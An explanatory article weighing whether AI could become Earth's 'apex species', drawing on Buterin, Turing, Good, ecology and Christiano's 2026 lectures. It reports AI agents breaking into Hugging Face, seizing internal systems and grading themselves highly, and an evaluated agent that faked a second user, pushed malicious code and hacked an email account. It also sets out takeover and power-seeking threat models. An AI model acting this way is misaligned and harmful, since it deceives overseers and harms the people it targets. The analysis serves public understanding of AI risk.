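# AI as an apex species, and what decides whether humans can intervene in its development

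## Where the idea of AI as an apex species comes from

In ecology, an apex predator is an animal that no other animal preys on. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have extended the term to the possibility that AI systems could come to hold the position on Earth that humans hold today. In this wider sense, an apex species is a kind of agent whose choices determine what happens to other agents, and which those agents cannot overrule. AI could fit this definition whether or not software is in any sense alive.

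The current wording goes back to Vitalik Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023. Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, was replying to a manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm. He thought the benefits of technology were so large that even a decade of delay would be a great loss, and he was uneasy about arguments for slowing down, with AI as his main exception.

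### What Buterin claimed

Buterin wrote that people who dismiss worries about AI tend to treat it as one more invention, like the printing press, aeroplanes, contraception and social media. Those inventions upset cultures and shifted balances of power, and many people opposed them, but on balance the pessimists turned out wrong. He put AI in a much smaller class because he saw it as a new type of mind that is rapidly gaining in intelligence, with "a serious chance of overtaking humans' mental faculties" and of "becoming the new apex species on the planet". He suggested that earlier members of that class included humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, the origin of life itself and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines surpassed people in physical strength.

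The comparisons support different conclusions. Humans did come to decide what happens to monkeys. But bacteria survived the rise of multicellular life and still thrive almost everywhere, including inside human bodies, and the Industrial Revolution left people in charge of machines much stronger than they were. A newcomer can surpass an older kind of thing in an important ability without ruling it. Buterin's sentence makes one claim about AI's ability and another about its position, and a reader could accept the first while doubting the second.

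Buterin's argument relied on what researchers call instrumental convergence. Whatever a superintelligent AI's ultimate goal is, acquiring resources and keeping itself safe would usually help achieve it. The Earth is full of resources, and humans could threaten the AI's safety. Buterin added that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting people that would still hold in situations its makers did not foresee.

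Buterin cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. He wrote that, on average, they saw a 5–10% chance that AI will literally kill everyone, and he compared this to a person's chance of dying from an injury or another non-biological cause. But the survey asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expected people to survive under AI rule could also have given a high answer. This wording fits the apex-species claim better than Buterin's summary does, because the claim is about disempowerment. The median answer was 5% to one version of the question and 10% to another, and only about 17% of the researchers contacted took part. The survey is weak evidence of the risk itself, because it records how worried one group of specialists was in 2022, and experience building AI systems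 doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction.

Headlines about a new apex species tended to leave out Buterin's caveats. He called the whole case a speculative hypothesis and said that people should be wary of stories with many steps. He concluded only that arguments which had survived more than a decade of scrutiny were worth worrying about "at least a little bit".

Buterin's claim also does not depend on humans going extinct. He had asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI in which they would want to live, and by far the most common answer was the Culture, a series of novels by Iain Banks. Its humans live in comfort, usually for about 400 years, alongside AIs known as Minds. Buterin objected that the Minds run everything and the humans amount to pets, so AI is the apex species there even though it treats humans kindly.

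### What the press added

News reports on the essay added a claim that Buterin did not make, that whether AI becomes the apex species depends on how humans intervene. His closest remark was about technology in general. He wrote that "We need active human intention to choose the directions that we want", because the pursuit of profit will not lead to them by itself. His examples came from environmental policy. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

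The paraphrase is a fair summary of Buterin's outlook, up to a point. He thought that deliberate effort changes where technology goes, and his own programme tries to do this by speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, published two days after the essay, noted that Buterin had brought together ideas that people often think are in tension.

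But the press paraphrase leaves out Buterin's time limit. He expected the strongest AI to pull ahead quickly, and he saw "no force that can push things back" once AIs have more power than people. On that view, intervention (a deliberate human act that stops, slows or redirects the development or operation of AI) can decide the outcome only while humans are still more powerful than AI. The paraphrase reads as though humans could intervene effectively at any time.

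### Butler, Turing, Good and Christiano

The idea is much older than computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were breeding their own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, well fed but owned. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if people thought this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun. The letter was half satirical, but the worry that people might depend on machines too much to stop them has stayed in the debate since.

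Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, gave a lecture in 1951 called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He credited Butler with the idea. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he said that even if humans could keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

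Turing was vague about why the machines would pull so far ahead. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on breaking German codes during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nobody has yet worked out how to guarantee that docility.

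The comparison of AI to a species came up again in November 2026, when Paul Christiano gave that year's Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he ended by saying that humanity has now created a "second species", more numerous and more intelligent than humans, and that conflict between the two is likely to grow.

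That wording should be treated with caution because it is a Spanish translation of an English talk. The same article also left out that his coin-flip estimate of an AI takeover assumed developers would build AI by the fastest and easiest route they could. The present tense may also be wrong, since BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans as a possibility four years from now. He put the same concern more plainly in the opening of the first lecture, printed in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), where he spoke of an "escalating conflict with the AI systems we build" and said that a takeover, even one that people survived, would end human sovereignty and self-determination.

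### How companies make and run a frontier model

Christiano himself found it peculiar that people could write some code, run it, and end up in a conflict with their own programs. This can happen because engineers write the procedure that trains an AI system, and the system's behaviour comes out of the training.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a company needs many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and a vast collection of text, computer code and images. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers. A training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The program then takes p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes an error, −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.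 It adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, and training builds all of these into the weights in a form that researchers can still only partly read.

A second stage of training makes a text predictor useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped to invent, people mark which of two answers they prefer. Engineers train a scoring program on those choices, then adjust the model's weights so that the model's answers score higher. Companies also train models on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing code that passes a test.

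Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can then run many copies at once. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and generating text about 2. By that rule, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating one token would take 2 × 10¹¹. If the training took 90 days, the same chips could generate about 30 trillion tokens in the next 90. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is close to 80,000 copies running continuously. The true figure would be lower, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, but the estimate helps explain why people who compare AI to a species talk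 about how many copies could exist.

According to *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, began a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 by giving his credentials: he is a human being, there is one of him, and he needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run as many instances of the model as the chips allow. Most leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and no company can recall.

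On its own, a model turns one piece of text into another. Developers make it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the task is finished. An agent can work through many steps with little supervision, and several agents can divide up a job and send each other messages.

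Alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard because training rewards whatever earns a high score, which may not be what they intended. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a summary of the lectures, gives Christiano's view that models increasingly cheat to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes lead to cleverer cheating. He does not expect his own method, RLHF, to solve this. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), he told reporters in October that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point. The problem would matter most with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, because people could no longer check the system's work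 by doing it themselves. Buterin's and Good's claims are largely about systems of that kind.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

No one had demonstrated a superintelligence by late 2026, but AI systems were doing work that until recently had required specialists. Christiano argued that AI's advances in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, BetaKit reported. Anthropic's model Claude, which in 2023 could neither interpret images nor search the web, this year helped solve a problem that had stumped mathematicians for 87 years, according to 80,000 Hours. In computer security, frontier systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, mentions that some people were calling the wave of disclosures "Black October". In July, during an OpenAI test, AI agents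 broke into the code-hosting site Hugging Face and, as El Diario de Sonora reported, took over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and gave themselves high marks. Ordinary paid work is a better guide to the breadth of AI's abilities, and the results there are more mixed. In Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano cites a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, built from freelance jobs of about 10 hours each. By his account, AI systems now complete around 40% of the jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier, but still fail at more than half.

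## What would make an AI the apex species

Doing freelance jobs well would not by itself give AI the position humans hold on Earth. Ecologists have several terms for a species that matters more than the species around it, but some of them describe humans poorly.

### Food chains, keystones and dominance

Ecologists rank organisms by trophic level, which depends on what they eat. Plants have a level of 1. An animal's level is 1 plus the average level of its food, weighted by how much of each food it eats:

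trophic level = 1 + Σ (share of each food in the diet × trophic level of that food)

A cow that eats only grass has a trophic level of 2, an animal that ate only cows would have a level of 3, and apex predators come near 5. In *Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level*, Bonhommeau and colleagues (2013) calculated a human trophic level of 2.21, the same as for a diet of 79% plants and 21% plant-eating animals. Scientific American reported that they used data on 102 types of food in 176 countries, and that the figure is for 2009. Humans have about the same trophic level as pigs and anchovies, and Bonhommeau and colleagues concluded that they "cannot be considered apex predators".

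Other ecologists objected that a world average hides what people do in particular places. On a coral reef where people catch 15 species of fish, the human trophic level is above 4, not far below a shark's. But neither number is a good measure of human power. A country of vegetarians would have a trophic level of 2 and could still clear all its forests with chainsaws and bulldozers.

A keystone species is one whose effect on its surroundings is large relative to its numbers. The American ecologist Robert Paine coined the term in the 1960s, after he used a crowbar to remove the starfish from a strip of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels that the starfish would have eaten took over the rock, and the number of species living there fell from 15 to eight. Many apex predators have similar effects. According to *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators*, their decline leaves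 too many plant-eaters and smaller predators behind. But a species can have this kind of influence without being in charge, as the starfish did when they shaped the whole shore but couldn't stop Paine from removing them.

The third idea is dominance, and it fits humans best. In its simplest form, it means making up most of the biomass, the total weight of living tissue. Wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute's account of the same research. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025) reported that their share of total mammal biomass has dropped from around half to roughly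 5%. A 2023 count by the same Weizmann laboratory put humans at about 390 million tonnes and domesticated mammals at 630 million, or 36% and 58% of all mammals by weight.

Wild animals are hard to count, and Santini and colleagues have challenged the laboratory's method. They extrapolated from local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85% of that weight came from ten species, and that Santini's method implies implausibly large populations. The dispute makes little difference here, because even if wild mammals weighed three times the laboratory's figure, they would still make up only about 14% of the total.

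Humans displaced most wild mammals and also increased the total mass of mammals on land. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, when nearly all of them were wild. The biomass of wild mammals has since fallen by roughly 85%, while the total for all land mammals has grown far beyond its old level because people used land to raise the animals they wanted.

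Humans are also unusual predators. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) found that people kill or capture 14,663 (31%) of the 46,755 vertebrate species examined. Humans exploited between 5 and 300 times as many species as each of 19 other predators did over the same geographic ranges. Only 55% of the exploited species are used for food, and on land, people take more species as pets than for food. A 2015 survey led by Darimont found that humans kill adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators.

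A species can use many others without controlling them. *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers* reconstructs the food webs around Sanak, in the North Pacific. In the nearshore waters, people fed on 122 kinds of organism, and Pacific cod, which nobody thinks controlled the ecosystem, fed on 124.

Humans differ from cod in that they remake their surroundings to suit themselves, which biologists call niche construction. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* traces how humans went from one more omnivorous primate to a species that alters the environment on a planetary scale, mostly through techniques that people learned from each other. Other animals now live with the results of human decisions. Government hunters and park rangers had killed off the wolf packs in Yellowstone National Park by the 1920s, and biologists brought wolves back in 1995 because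 people had changed their minds. The wolves could not affect either decision. Humans are an apex species in this sense, and a claim that AI will replace them has to use the term in the same sense.

### Whether AI can be a species

Biologists disagree about what a species is. Many textbooks start from Ernst Mayr's 1942 definition of a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. AI models don't breed, but engineers can copy them exactly and change a copy by training it further.

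Engineers can also merge two models. The simplest method is to average each pair of corresponding weights, w = (w₁ + w₂)/2. This often works if both models are altered copies of the same earlier model. If the models were trained separately from different random starting weights, it usually produces a useless model, because the weight at a given position does a different job in each. This is a little like the barrier between species that can't interbreed, but developers can get around it by training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on many of its abilities even when the two have no common ancestor. Bacteria are a closer comparison than animals, since they multiply by copying themselves and also pick up genes from distant relatives. Biologists still sort bacteria into species, though they disagree a good deal about it.

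It is just as unclear what a single member of an AI species would be. Ten thousand running copies of a model have the same weights, but each has its own task and record of what it has done. Someone could reasonably count them as one individual or as ten thousand.

These puzzles matter less to the apex claim than they seem to. Humans hold the apex position as a kind, even though no person or council decides for all of them and they often fight each other. Rival AI systems from different companies could hold it in the same way, as long as the winner of any given dispute was an AI, no matter which one. So "species" can usefully mean a kind of agent rather than one particular machine. The word is misleading if readers take it to imply that AI systems would feel loyalty to each other, or that natural selection must have shaped them.

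In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin asked whether AI is the next big tool or "the alternative to man", a question that doesn't depend on whether AI counts as a species. He granted that it had absolutely been a tool so far. A tool can change the world enormously, as the plough did, while people go on making the decisions.

### A working definition

In the first of his Hinton Lectures, the text of which he and Wiblin published, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. AI would hold the apex position after such a takeover.

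Humans call the shots without having total control. They can't prevent earthquakes, and they have been trying to get rid of rats for centuries. An AI with similar limits could still be the apex species, but control of one area of life wouldn't be enough. BetaKit paraphrased Christiano as describing AI that overpowers governments and calls the shots "in a domain where humans previously had control", which could describe something much narrower than what he said.

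The military comparison also needs a repair. One person can't stop the US military, but Americans acting together through elections and Congress can, and for that reason it is under human control. The test should therefore be about what people could do together. On that basis, AI systems are the apex species if they meet three conditions:

- They pursue goals that they would keep pursuing if the people who built them objected.
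- Their choices settle the large questions about what happens on Earth, including what happens to people.
- No group of humans that could realistically form would be able to overrule them.

The systems don't need to be conscious to meet these conditions.

AI systems are the apex species if they would win most important disagreements with humans when both sides try to get their way. While humans and AI systems want the same thing, the outcome doesn't show who is in control, so humans could lose the apex position some time before they found out.

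This makes the claim different from saying that AI is smarter than people. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, argues that AI has surpassed humans in intelligence or will within a couple of years, and compares the future to sleeping next to a tiger. The comparison illustrates danger better than control. A tiger can easily kill an unarmed person, yet people decide where tigers live and whether any survive. In the subtitle, Smith adds that humanity's destiny is now mostly out of its own hands, which is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

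Human extinction is also separate from AI becoming the apex species. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon after it if humans could no longer keep their environment habitable, but his definition doesn't require deaths. Humans could also die out without AI replacing them as the apex species. For example, an AI system might help someone release a disease that killed everyone, and then stop working when the power stations ran out of fuel.

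People most often confuse AI that rules with AI that a few people use to rule. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He warned that if AI companies succeed in controlling their systems, they will have made "a new artificial species of superintelligences" that obeys a tiny handful of people. By the definition above, those people would hold the apex position, with the AI as their tool.

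The two situations might look the same to everyone else from day to day, since both would involve machines they couldn't overrule. But human rulers grow old, quarrel, and sometimes give in to a crowd or to their own families, and people have brought down many rulers whose power once looked permanent.

Such an arrangement might not last, either. Buterin asked his readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. He strongly believed that, given enough time to talk, they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free, though he hadn't tested this. If he is right, the owners of a much more intelligent machine could keep their legal title to it long after they had stopped making the decisions.

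### Hard cases

Large numbers don't show that a kind of agent is in control. Domesticated mammals outweigh wild ones by about ten to one, but people choose when these animals breed, what they eat and when they die. Similarly, billions of AI systems could exist and do only what people told them to, and the human population could grow and prosper under AI rule, as cattle have under human rule.

A pandemic virus fails to qualify as an apex species for another reason: it has no goals and makes no choices. In 2020 a virus changed the daily lives of billions of people, and for months no government could stop it. But it couldn't plan against people's efforts, so they could study it and develop vaccines without having to outwit it. Some AI accidents likewise wouldn't make an AI the apex species. A program with no aim beyond copying itself from computer to computer would be more like a virus, even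 if it did enormous damage and was very hard to remove.

A large corporation organises human choices, including very bad ones, so it is not a separate apex species, even though it pursues goals and can outlive its founders. The East India Company once ruled much of India with its own army, and most of the people under it had no say. But its directors, shareholders and soldiers were all human, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. This would change if AI systems came to fill every post from which a person could object. Humans could lose control that way without any open conflict.

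It is harder to classify an AI that runs everything but can still be switched off. Suppose AI systems manage the farms, banks, hospitals and armies, and a group of officials holds a working switch. Humans formally remain the apex species, but whether they are in fact depends on what would happen if the officials tried to use the switch. The British monarch can legally refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since 1708, and few people think a monarch could do it now and keep the power. The switch might be similarly useless. The officials might not notice that anything was wrong, the AI systems might talk them out of acting, or the shutdown might work but leave cities without food within a week.

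The last possibility shows that the definition has no exact boundary. Humans can overrule an AI if shutting it down would cause a month of hardship, but only in a nominal sense if the shutdown would kill most of the people it was meant to protect. Reasonable people will disagree about where between these two cases humans lose real control.

An AI that ruled kindly, like the Minds in Banks's Culture novels, would still qualify, even if the humans always got what they wanted and so were never overruled. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a similar point about human masters. He argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. People who care only about how well human lives go may not find this troubling. The definition leaves open whether they should, since it concerns who holds power and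 not whether they use it well.

The definition works badly for an AI that is powerful enough to ignore every human on Earth but gives way whenever humans ask it to. People can overrule such an AI only because it lets them. If its obedience is dependable and people can check and repair it, the AI is best thought of as a very powerful tool. If people can neither check nor repair it, they keep control only as long as it behaves well, and it is hard to say who holds the apex position.

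Buterin hoped that humans would avoid the contest by merging with their machines. He thought that unless a world government could catch every small group working with a few chips, someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. Humans working with tools in their hands could not keep up. So he proposed bringing humans and AI together in stages. The first would be software in which a person and an AI take turns on the same piece of work. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, and would cut the communication delay between them from seconds to milliseconds. Later stages would improve the brain through biology, and perhaps upload minds to computers.

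He preferred this route because involving a person at each step would leave less of the high-level planning to the AI, making it less likely to do something people would hate. He thought it would also give developers something to build, whereas people worried about AI usually tell them to stop. He acknowledged that some of the steps are irreversible, that they might give powerful people further advantages, and that a device able to read and write to people's minds has its own dangers. He wanted an open-source movement focused on security to lead the work instead of private companies.

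Whether merging with AI would keep humans the apex species depends on which part of the combined system makes the decisions. One test is to imagine replacing the human part with a button that always approves. If the system would still make the same choices, the human isn't making the decisions.

A faster connection between brain and computer shortens the time it takes to send a thought, but the brain still needs perhaps a third of a second to make even a simple choice. In that time, a machine running a thousand times faster would do what takes a person more than five minutes of thinking. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suspected that merging was a vain hope. An uploaded mind could run as fast as its hardware allowed, but people would have to decide whether it was still a human being, and people who didn't upload would share the planet with minds that thought much faster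 than they did.

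## Whether greater intelligence would bring dominance

People who worry about sharing the planet with much faster minds usually assume that the more capable kind of mind would end up in charge. The best-known argument for this is the second species argument, which has four steps:

1. Humans decide what happens to other species because of their cognitive abilities.
2. AI systems will come to exceed humans in those abilities.
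3. The AI systems may have aims that conflict with human aims.
4. AI systems may therefore come to decide what happens to humans.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a reference page from the group whose survey Buterin cited, argues more bluntly that humans lose control once a cognitively superior "species" appears. The conclusion doesn't follow without a claim about the AI's aims, which the page's argument leaves out, because an AI could be far more capable than people and still do what they asked.

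### Gorillas, chimpanzees and the off switch

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", as Russell puts it in a sentence quoted in Butterick's *Domination*. Russell thinks the outcome for humans depends on how engineers build the machines. The standard approach is to give a machine a fixed objective, but it is very hard to specify an objective completely and correctly. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he expects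 would make them more deferential and easier to control.

In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals hadn't flicked the off switch to humanity, since they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this. He did not expect people to keep such a machine locked up for ever, so he wanted it to share human values, which would make it safe even after it escaped.

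Ngo (2020) argues in *AGI safety from first principles* that humans control the world by coordinating complex societies and using advanced technology, and that AI would have to surpass them at such tasks to become dominant. If the systems then didn't want to obey, humans might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. For Ngo, the systems would also have to be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, so even a highly intelligent program that answers a question and stops would not be a rival.

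The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written both a very short version of the argument and a very long one. The short one, from Carlsmith (2024), has a single premise, that advanced AI would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and concludes "That's scary". He likes it as a way to prompt an intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic". The long version, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replaces the comparison between species with six claims about the years up to 2070:

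- People will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
- They will have strong incentives to do so.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
- Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
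- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that all six claims are true, and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. The combined chance can be low even if each claim is likely. If each claim had a 60% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all six are true would be about 5%.

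### Why humans came out on top

Among other animals, greater intelligence rarely brings control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, as Carlsmith points out, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton warned in Toronto that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. But few animals other than humans control less intelligent species, so the argument generalises from a single case.

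Even a human brain does little on its own. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but apparently didn't prepare it properly, which may have helped to kill them. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that a single human without tools or education would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

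The timing of human dominance also suggests that brains are only part of the explanation. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, but most of its growth in numbers and power came after farming began about 12,000 years ago. Human brains did not get bigger in that time, but each generation inherited more knowledge, and more people could work together.

Culture explains human dominance better than individual intelligence does, but this is less reassuring about AI than it might seem. Culture only helps minds that can learn it. Chimpanzees can't learn from books, but AI models can learn from a large share of what people have written. Every copy of a model also has the same skills, whereas each new surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning.

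Carlsmith notes that AI systems can also work in groups and invent technology. He adds that human organisations such as companies remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that an organisation made up entirely of AIs would not be. There are early signs of cooperation between AIs. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk described many agents coordinating in real time during the Hugging Face break-in in July.

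An AI smarter than any person might still be unable to dominate humanity. AI systems working together would have to defeat whole human societies, with their laws, factories, armies and any AI that still works for them. That would take much more than beating an expert in a test.

### From test results to politics, war and industry

A calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic, but that gives it no power over people. Carlsmith therefore specifies abilities that give power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.

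One reason to expect AI to surpass people at these is that brains have physical limits that computers don't share. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can run at two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. A large model needs many billions of operations to produce a single token, though, so computers don't think ten million times faster than people. The comparison shows that minds much faster than ours are physically possible, but not how good they would be at politics.

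Mathematics is also unusually easy for AI to practise. A model can attempt the same proof thousands of times while a computer program checks each attempt. Elections and wars can't be rerun like this, and their results may take years to become clear. Much of what a good politician knows was also never written down. AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics well before it becomes superhuman at politics. Christiano doubts that this gap would protect people for long. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano argued that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience.

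Scientific ability doesn't automatically bring political power. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Seventy scientists signed it, but Truman probably never saw it. The scientists knew how to make the bomb, but the government owned it and decided how to use it. But the scientists had built it for the government willingly, and an AI with aims of its own might not hand over what it invented.

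In his keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a broader case against sudden change. He argued that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His research group studies what matters besides capability when people use AI in the real world. A hospital, for example, may take years to adopt a system that already does well in tests. But his argument covers AI that people choose to adopt, not AI that breaks into a hospital's computers. He also makes an exception for a future discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, the development that worries Christiano most.

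In his second Hinton Lecture, Christiano described the advantages he thinks AI would have in a conflict with humans. According to BetaKit (2026), he said increasingly powerful systems could attack computer networks, manipulate people, create new weapons, and take over robots and other infrastructure.

The evidence for these advantages varies. AI agents have already carried out real computer break-ins. There is less evidence of manipulation, but Field reports a case that Christiano described. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its task. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. It also broke into a maintainer's email. This is alarming, but deceiving a software maintainer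 is far short of controlling a government. The claims about robots and new weapons are mostly forecasts.

Christiano doesn't think an AI would need to persuade everybody. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to regain control, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. Political conflicts already produce this kind of confusion, so the prediction doesn't depend on an AI having unprecedented powers of persuasion.

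Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, told Mounk that human extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and ranked it with the chance that aliens might land tomorrow. He still accepts much of the claim about AI's abilities, and has argued at times that something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, may already exist.

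The alien comparison is weak, because companies are deliberately trying to build AI that surpasses people, and no one is making a similar effort to bring aliens to Earth. Kaplan makes a stronger point when he says that people already understand the dangers of biological warfare and nuclear war. But these dangers overlap with Christiano's concerns, since new weapons are among the advantages he attributes to AI.

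Sceptics can also point out how quickly Christiano's estimates have changed. Infobae, citing Gizmodo, reported that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By November he called the three-year risk high, and he told Patel there was a reasonable chance that within a year companies would build systems that humans could hardly compete with or control. Christiano had seen new evidence in between, including October's advances in mathematics, and he says that any number is a subjective opinion. His change of mind is a reason to examine that evidence, but it doesn't show how an advantage in research would become control over a country.

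### Why an AI would seek power

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. But an AI could come into conflict with people even if it didn't care about dominance, because power is useful for almost any goal, and agents with very different goals therefore tend to seek it. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and Buterin's argument relied on it.

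An OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith describes shows how AI agents can learn to control resources without being rewarded for it. Researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to drag blocks across the entrance to their room and lock them in place. The seekers then learned to move a ramp into position and climb over, so the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room. The hiders had no use for the ramp themselves, but controlling it denied the seekers a way in.

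Power in this sense means having many options. Suppose an agent can reach m outcomes by one course of action and n different outcomes by another. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that the second course can lead to the favourite is n / (m + n). With one outcome on the first course and nine on the second, that chance is 90%. An agent would therefore choose the course with more options under most possible goals. Bostrom lists things that are useful for almost any goal, including staying in existence, preventing changes to one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

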